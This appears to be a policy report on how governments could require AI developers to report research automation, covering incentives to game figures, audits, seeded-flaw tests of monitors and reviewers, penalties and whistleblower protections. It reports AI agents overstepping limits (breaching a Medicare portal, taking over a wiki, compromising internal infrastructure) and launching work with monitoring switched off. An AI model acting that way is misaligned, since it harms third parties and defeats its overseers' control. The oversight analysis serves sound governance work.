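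OpenAI's incident reports show how informative a voluntary account can be. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The timeline shows that OpenAI noticed the problem quickly but was slow to act on it, which would be much more useful to a government planning for emergencies than a count that recorded only one incident.

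OpenAI chose what to publish and when. Its September account of its research described a pause in training after one serious incident and said that agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged days earlier that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and that the company had failed to disclose the takeover.

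In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Slow detection, legal caution or concealment could have caused this delay, and the dates alone don't show which did.

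Both incidents involved somebody else's website, so people outside the company had a chance to discover them. Outsiders would have no such chance if an agent sabotaged an experiment inside OpenAI. Readers therefore can't tell from the published cases how many internal incidents the company has missed or left out.

### How reporting could change what developers do

The examples so far mostly involve companies changing their reports without changing their research. A reporting duty could also change how companies run their research, and some of the conditions for that already exist.

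| Change in conduct | Observed without a reporting duty | Inferred effect of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal sign-offs | One developer said its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand | Companies add approvals to lower their automation level, and people read less before each one |
| Less monitoring | Developers' monitoring has gaps | A company that faces penalties for its incident count puts off closing them |
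| Moving work | OpenAI's computing shifted to models outside a restriction | Developers move automated projects to affiliates or contractors that don't have to report |
| Informing rivals | Anthropic withheld evidence that it said could speed up other developers | Companies that see they are behind automate faster |

Sign-offs would be the easiest to add. Suppose ten engineers each spend five hours a day reviewing AI's work, or 3,000 minutes in all. They can spend half an hour on each change if there are 100 a day, but only one minute if there are 3,000. In both cases, the company can report that people approved every change. The time spent on each change would show the difference, unless engineers learned to leave changes open on their screens while they did something else.

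A company could find fewer incidents by not expanding its monitoring as its number of agents grows. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If that number kept rising, a fixed team of reviewers would see a shrinking share of the agents' work. A regulator would notice only if it also asked what share of the work the company monitored.

Moving work to an affiliate would be harder to detect from the reports, because the affiliate wouldn't file one. An investigator could start by examining payments for computing, shared staff and the origin of new training methods. But a developer could have ordinary commercial reasons for such a partnership, as factories had for using less of a chemical.

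Even honest figures could be dangerous because they inform rivals. A published figure could show which company was ahead even if it revealed none of the technical details that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Pistillo and colleagues quote developers who expect that an early lead could become a lasting one once models help build their successors. A company that learned its main rival had automated twice as much of its research might cut back on human review to catch up. Nobody has shown that published figures have had this effect, and companies already learn a good deal about each other from new models and from staff who change jobs.

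### Pressure to report more automation, and less

Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention, but a high figure may impress investors and help attract staff.

OpenAI said in the autumn of 2025 that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it declared that it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that definition even if people had to step in during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI may well have earned the label, but it set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring itself.

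A developer could satisfy both investors and a regulator with true statements, by telling investors that AI writes more than 90% of its code and telling the regulator that people make every major decision. The regulator therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting every figure in the same direction. It can ask for the measures that investors see, calculated the same way, and question the company about any difference.

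## Design features for reporting that is hard to game

A regulator can't insist on seeing the figures that investors see unless a law entitles it to them. The law's drafters must decide who will use the reports, who must file them, what they must contain, who may read them, how to check them and what happens to a company that lies. Nobody has tried most of the options on AI developers, so the evidence comes mainly from other industries. A feature that blocks one kind of gaming can make another kind easier.

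### A reader and a decision for each figure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure policies on subjects from restaurant hygiene to corporate finance. They concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. Users have to act on the information, and the organisations that disclose it have to notice and respond. Los Angeles restaurants post a hygiene grade where customers see it as they choose where to eat. A family choosing a house needs far more effort to use the Toxics Release Inventory.

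A drafter can apply this test by naming who will read each figure and what they would do if it doubled. An emergency planner needs to know how long a company takes to stop a misbehaving agent, while an official enforcing a cap needs to know the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement. Leaving out figures that wouldn't change anyone's decision reduces information overload. The drawback is that some records prove useful only later, as investigators have found with bank reports about people they came to suspect.

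If a government uses the same figure for planning and for enforcement, companies have a reason to distort it. The government could promise not to base caps or penalties on the figures it collects for planning, and companies would probably answer more frankly. But it would then have to collect and audit separate figures for any cap, and companies might doubt that it would keep its promise in a crisis.

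### Who reports, and about what

A law can apply to companies based on their model size, revenue, speed or the computing power they use for research. Model size is the easiest to check but is a poor measure of automation. Research computing is a better measure, because a laboratory can't run thousands of agents without it. However, companies would argue over which computing counts as research.

A law could cover any company that meets at least one of several thresholds, keep it covered for two years after it falls below all of them, and ask for a one-page report from companies somewhat below the thresholds. The plant that cut its solvent use from 12,000 pounds to 9,900 would have stayed in the inventory under such rules. Smaller companies would have more paperwork. The law would also have to count research that affiliates and contractors do for a developer, so that developers couldn't avoid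 reporting automated projects by moving them there.

The unit of reporting also matters. Reports on each model miss what happens between releases, and company-wide averages hide lines of research that AI runs alone. Reporting by research line solves both problems, but lets the company decide where one line ends and another begins. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines a unit of work by its purpose and effect, regardless of its size or how many agents produced it. The definition was written for a different use, but an auditor could use it to challenge a company that had reported two lines as one.

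Computing power can be used to check whether a developer has reported all its lines of research. If a developer used 100,000 chips for research and the lines in its report accounted for 88,000, it would have to explain how it used the other 12,000. To hide a project, the developer would have to keep it small or disguise it as part of another line. The disadvantage is that a rival or thief who obtained a breakdown by line could see which ideas the developer was prioritizing.

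### Several measures read together

A single measure can miss a change in how people review code. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in more than 2,000 open-source repositories related to AI. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level, and to 36% for changes that did involve AI. Fewer comments may partly reflect better code, and frontier companies may work differently. Still, a regulator who saw only the share of changes reviewed would have had no reason to ask whether reviews had become less thorough.

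Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in major decisions while people were also finding more defects in its work. Pistillo and colleagues would combine the automation level with the resources agents can use without asking permission, above all computing power for experiments. An agent that makes code run faster on existing chips and one that designs new models and launches its own training runs might both be at AL4, but the second could do much more damage.

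The regulator also has to decide how many warning signs it needs before acting. Suppose it follows three independent measures, each of which looks alarming by chance in 10% of months. If it acts on any one alarming measure, it will act in 27% of months when nothing is wrong. If it waits for two, that falls to about 3%. But waiting makes gaming easier, because a company whose three measures all look alarming would need to improve only two of them to avoid action. The regulator could ask questions after one warning and impose limits only after several.

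These comparisons require every company to use the same definitions and keep them. A company that wants to change its method could give the regulator 60 days' notice, explain why, and report the figure both ways for a year. This would expose most attempts to manipulate figures through definitions, though writing good definitions can take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal for federal law, notes that the government still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident four years after Congress required such reports. It also objects that the government would develop ways to measure self-improvement together with the companies it was measuring. Provisional definitions would let reporting start sooner, provided the law gave someone other than the companies the final decision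 on them.

### Frequency and triggers

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. A quarterly report that arrives a month after the quarter ends could therefore describe some agents that are half as capable as the current ones. Monthly reports would be more current but noisier, and a small office would have three times as many to read.

A threshold is also harder to game if it applies to the latest twelve months, recalculated every month, rather than to a calendar year. With a calendar-year threshold, a developer can postpone a December release to January and move its effect into the next year's figure. The same delay gains the developer only one month when the figure is recalculated monthly.

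Companies should report some events at once, such as a serious incident, a line of research in which AI has begun to lead every task, or an agent making a decision the company had reserved for people. Pistillo and colleagues would also have companies report how long they take to deal with warnings, from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. If an incident set off 5,000 flags and people reviewed them at Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 a week, the review would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a growing delay could warn the government that the company's reviewers were losing control.

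A company could shorten the delay by making its monitors less sensitive, so a regulator should consider this measure alongside a test of how much the monitors miss. Duties could also grow in stages rather than in one large step. For example, a company might have to report more often when progress reaches 1.5 times its earlier speed, and undergo a closer audit at 1.75 times.

### Confidential detail and public totals

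The details most useful to a regulator would often help a company's rivals too. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They think this would suit figures on AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and capital share.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) generally favors publication, except for especially sensitive information. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-level technical facts, and that public interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns. The first argument is persuasive for general facts about how AI improves, but weaker for a company's own automation figures, which could push a rival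 that is behind to cut back on human review.

With so few companies, even an industry average reveals something about a developer's rivals. If five developers report the share of their research that AI leads, and the government publishes an average of 40%, a developer at 60% can work out that the other four average 35%. Publishing a range, or waiting six months, would reveal less to rivals but also to the public.

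If reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has ignored them. A legislative committee or an independent inspector with access to the full reports could check. The public could also see the definitions, the auditor's name and whether the auditor got everything it asked for, since none of this would help a rival build a better model.

### Automatic logs and assigned auditors

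Staff who compile figures by hand must make many judgements, and some will favour the company. A law could instead require companies to keep automatic logs of agents' work, code changes and computing jobs, and have auditors run the same program on every company's logs. This would remove many differences in counting but would miss unlogged work. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's account of its monitoring covers only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI claims to monitor its frontier models in "most" settings. OpenAI's agents have also launched work with monitoring switched off. Auditors could estimate how much is missing by comparing the computing power used by logged jobs with the company's total.

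Logs also contain trade secrets and a detailed record of what employees do. Keeping the logs on the company's premises would reduce the risk of theft. Banning their use in staff appraisals would help preserve candor, since engineers who expect their managers to read everything may move frank discussions to channels that aren't logged.

Gujarat's experiment supports having someone other than the company choose and pay its auditors. If six organisations were qualified to audit five developers, a regulator could rule out pairings with a conflict of interest, assign auditors by lot every three years, and pay them from a levy on all five developers. It would also have to ban side contracts like those that compromised China's monitoring firms. Three years would be long enough for auditors to learn how a company works, but also to become too friendly with it, so a second organisation would need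 to regrade a sample of their work.

Finding six qualified organisations may be the main difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues say the market for such auditors is new and small, and that most of them depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. A legal right of access would remove that dependence but would not add any experts. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September, may help build a pool of auditors. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's independent verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum requirements.

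### Seeded tests

Records show whether a person approved a change, but not whether that person would have noticed a flaw. An auditor could check this with a seeded test, hiding flaws, such as code changes that contain a backdoor, among the agents' ordinary work. The auditor would keep a list of the flaws, count how many the company caught, and remove the rest before they could reach a real model.

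Pistillo and colleagues cite two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration inserts fake images of weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. Both tests measure performance directly, because whoever sets the test knows the right answer.

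For AI research, Pistillo and colleagues would measure the share of flaws that either the automated monitors or the people reviewing their alerts miss. Suppose an auditor plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 80, and people recognise 60 of those as real problems. The monitors have missed 20%, but the company as a whole has missed 40%.

Testing with more flaws gives a more precise estimate of a company's miss rate. If a company misses 10 of 50 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 11% to 33%. If it misses 100 of 500, the interval narrows to about 17% to 24%.

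A detection rate also makes incident counts easier to compare. Dividing the number of incidents a company reports by the share of planted flaws it catches gives a rough estimate of how many it really had. The estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful when an agent is trying to hide what it does.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has already run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Apollo would be an obvious candidate to run one, so it has some stake in the recommendation, but the precedents don't depend on Apollo's own claims.

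A developer that tested its own reviewers by planting flaws could choose obvious ones or warn the reviewers. Even with an outside auditor, human and AI reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. Auditors could reduce this problem by spreading tests across the year and copying flaws from real incidents. They could also test major decisions this way, for example by having an agent submit a flawed proposal for a training run and checking whether the people in charge reject it.

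### Asking staff to explain the work

A company's reviewers could catch most planted flaws even if nobody there understood how a new system worked. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test that understanding in something like an oral exam.

An auditor chooses an important piece of work, such as a new training method, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For every important part of the design, code and process, at least one member has to give a thorough explanation. The members also have to show that they know the results well, but they don't have to explain model behavior that nobody in the industry could explain.

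The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause releasing anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. The whole unit can lose its authority to release systems after repeated failures.

If a fraction f of a company's work would fail, the probability that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

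If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, that chance drops to 58%, and auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%. A modest programme could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single badly understood project unless auditors also used warning signs to choose which projects to audit.

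These audits are attractive partly because the surest way to pass is to understand the work. The main way to game them is to cram, so auditors would look for notes and decisions from the time of the work and require people to say what they had learned since. Bodkin and colleagues want the meetings to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's appraisal. That may be hard when everyone present knows that a failure could delay a release.

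No frontier company has tried the method, and its inventors acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. They suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not stop any work.

### Making false reports unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will misreport if the gain is larger than the penalty it expects to pay. If G is the gain, p the probability that someone detects the false report and F the penalty, misreporting pays when

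G > p × F

so the penalty has to exceed G ÷ p to deter it. Suppose a false automation figure lets a developer avoid a cap for a few weeks, which is worth $50 million.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

Even if detection were certain, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter this company, which stands to gain $50 million. Prosecutors might charge a company with many violations, but at a 20% chance of detection, they would need to charge more than 250 for the expected fine to exceed the gain. A fine based on turnover grows with the company. A 3% fine could reach $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover.

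A penalty doesn't have to be a fine: Cruise lost its permits. If the regulator can cancel the company's gain, for example by taking away the extra computing time, the penalty on top of that only has to exceed G × (1 − p) ÷ p, where G is the gain and p is the chance of detection. For a $50 million gain and a 20% chance of detection, that is $200 million.

The formula leaves out people who would report honestly without any threat, and executives who fear prison or disgrace more than a fine. Still, lawmakers can influence all three of its terms. Audits and seeded tests raise p. Gradual duties lower G, because a company gains much less by reporting 1.9 if no large new duties begin at 2.

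Very large fines can also do harm by prompting a flood of defensive reports, as the "crying wolf" model showed for banks. The law could reserve such fines for companies that lie, withhold what the regulator asked for or destroy records. A company that honestly misjudged one doubtful event would face a much milder penalty.

### Protecting people who report

A company that discovers an incident compares the cost of reporting it with the cost of staying silent. Suppose the government has a 20% chance of finding out anyway and would then fine the company $10 million, so silence has an expected cost of $2 million. If reporting would lead to $5 million in penalties and lawsuits, the company will be tempted to keep quiet. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $1 million would make reporting cheaper than silence.

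Experience with Denmark's law and NASA's system suggests that a safe harbour increases reporting. For AI, it could cover incidents reported within 72 hours and bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report against the company. This would weaken accountability, because someone harmed by an agent could not use the report in a lawsuit against the company. The law could limit this problem by keeping logs and other underlying evidence available in court and by excluding deliberate acts, concealment and failures to fix a known problem from the protection. Each exclusion would need a clear definition, or companies would hesitate to rely on the safe harbour.

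People disagree about how reporting would affect lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, who argued that participating in a reporting system would help companies prove in court that they had acted reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that reporting could lead to litigation. Data breach lawyers already act as if Thierer is right, so explicit legal protection seems necessary. Jeanmarie also suggested mandatory reports for severe events and voluntary ones for near misses, which would keep the number of reports manageable while giving staff somewhere to send lesser concerns.

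Employees can also report a company that stays silent. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a woman. If each of 100 employees had an independent 1% chance of telling the government about a false report, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. At 2% each, it would be 87%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ, but small changes in individual willingness can greatly change the chance that someone reports. With a 63% chance of detection, the penalty needed in the earlier example falls from $250 million to about $79 million.

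SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. According to Fist and colleagues, this protection could cover reports about automated research if the employee reasonably believes that the research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee who reported a false automation figure might not be protected if the company had published it voluntarily and the danger was unclear. Requiring companies to publish the figure would therefore also strengthen protection for employees who expose a false one.

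### A pilot and a review date

A pilot would let a government find bad measures before much depended on them. For a year, the government could penalise false statements but attach no consequences to high or low figures. It could also test whether reporting changes conduct. For a developer with 40 lines of research, the regulator could randomly choose 20 for detailed reporting in the first six months. If reviewers then spent less time on each change in those 20 lines but not in the others, the reporting would be the likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because engineers often work on several lines.

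Companies would know that the results of a one-year pilot could shape the permanent rule, so they might behave unusually well until the pilot ended. A year is also a long time at the current pace of AI research. The government could keep existing incident reporting duties in force during the pilot. It could also set the review date in advance and list what the review would examine, such as whether anyone used the reports, whether work had moved to affiliates, and whether staff were writing fewer internal memos.

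SB 53 has a weaker form of this feature. It directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), but these take effect only if the Legislature acts.

Measures need regular revision, but they also need to stay stable. AI's share of code is becoming less informative as it approaches 100%, but a regulator that replaced its measures every year couldn't track trends. One solution is to keep a small core of measures fixed for several years and add new ones alongside it, with at least a year's overlap before dropping an old one. Companies could learn to game the core, so they shouldn't be able to predict which days auditors will check, which flaws they will plant or which staff they will interview.

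### Voluntary reports and direct limits

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish automation figures but oppose a law requiring it. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents describing how a model should behave. One of their tests for any policy is that it should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Voluntary reporting does poorly on this test because a company that publishes its figures tells its rivals more than it learns from them.

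One advantage of voluntary figures is that companies have less reason to distort a number that triggers no regulatory action. Thierer also argued that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents. That would reduce overload, but a government that received only incident reports would learn about a dangerous degree of automation after something had gone wrong.

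The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would let a federal agency sign an agreement to test a developer's model before release only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build it. The developer could supply either a metric it already used or an estimate of the work AI did without human review, along with the method behind the estimate. Using existing metrics keeps costs low and makes it harder to invent a special figure for the government, but the results would not be comparable between companies. A developer could also avoid the disclosure requirement by declining the testing agreement.

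Some proposals would limit automated research rather than measure it, including Khanna's plan to ban self-improving models and California's proposed cap on computing power. Reporting alone doesn't stop the research, which may have moved on by the time a government has read a report and passed another law. But a cap requires more reliable figures than any that companies now publish, and it gives companies a stronger reason to distort them.

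Some limits are easier to check because an auditor can look for violations without estimating a speed or a percentage. For example, a law could require a named person to approve every large training run, or forbid agents to weaken their own monitoring. However, a person who approves whatever an agent suggests would satisfy the first rule. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which respondents doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research. One said that red lines become less relevant to the danger as they become more concrete.

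### How current laws and bills score

The table scores the main laws and proposals on seven of these features. "Partly" means a weaker version, and a dash means the term is unconfirmed. The fines column uses the $250 million from the deterrence example. The FRONTIER Act's scores are for the version introduced in July, which would require confidential summaries of internal-use risk. It would also require audits by organisations that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

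Neither of the two state laws calls for automation figures. The Whitesides bill does, but it sets no penalty, schedule or common definitions. Only the EU's fines could exceed $250 million, and only for a company with worldwide turnover above about $8.3 billion.

| Law or proposal | Automation figures | Common definitions | Independent check | Confidential channel | Fine above $250 million | Whistleblower protection | Scheduled review |
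|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: yearly recommendations |
| RAISE Act, New York | No | — | — | — | No | — | — |
| EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the largest companies | Yes | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | — | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Partly: regulator could set oversight levels | — | Yes, by government evaluators | — | — | — | — |
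| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Yes, on request | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Government Operations Agency, California | Yes | — | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, California | Partly: share of computing power | — | Yes | — | — | — | Partly: caps change quarterly |
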